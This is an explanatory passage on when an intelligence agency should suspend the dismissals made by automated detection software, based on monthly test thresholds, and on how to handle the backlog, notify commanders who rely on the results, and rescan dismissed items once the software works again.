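The agency should also decide in advance what test result will make it stop relying on the software's dismissals. For example, it could run 139 test items every month and suspend dismissals if the software detects fewer than 118. If the true detection rate is still 90 per cent, a result that low will occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time, or once in four years. If the rate has fallen to 80 per cent, the result will be below 118 about nine times in ten.

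Other reasons to suspend it include an untested update, a gap in the records, or a new kind of sensor. A single miss just below the threshold usually isn't a good reason, because whoever set the threshold accepted that some genuine items would fall below it. A confirmed threat that received one of the lowest possible scores is much more worrying, since it suggests the software can't recognise that kind of threat at all.

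Analysts can't read everything during a suspension, because the 999,000 items dismissed each day would take about 83,000 hours to read. The agency should limit the suspension to the affected source or region, go back to the last version of the software that passed its tests, and lower the threshold there as far as analysts' time allows. It should hold the remaining items without marking them as harmless.

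When the agency stops trusting the software that searches an area, it also has to tell the people who rely on the results. Otherwise, a commander who sees no launchers reported in a valley may conclude that there are none.

Once the software is working again, the agency should run it on everything it dismissed since the last test it passed. With monthly tests, that could be 30 million items, but the software can process them and send analysts only the items it newly flags, starting with those where a warning could still help.
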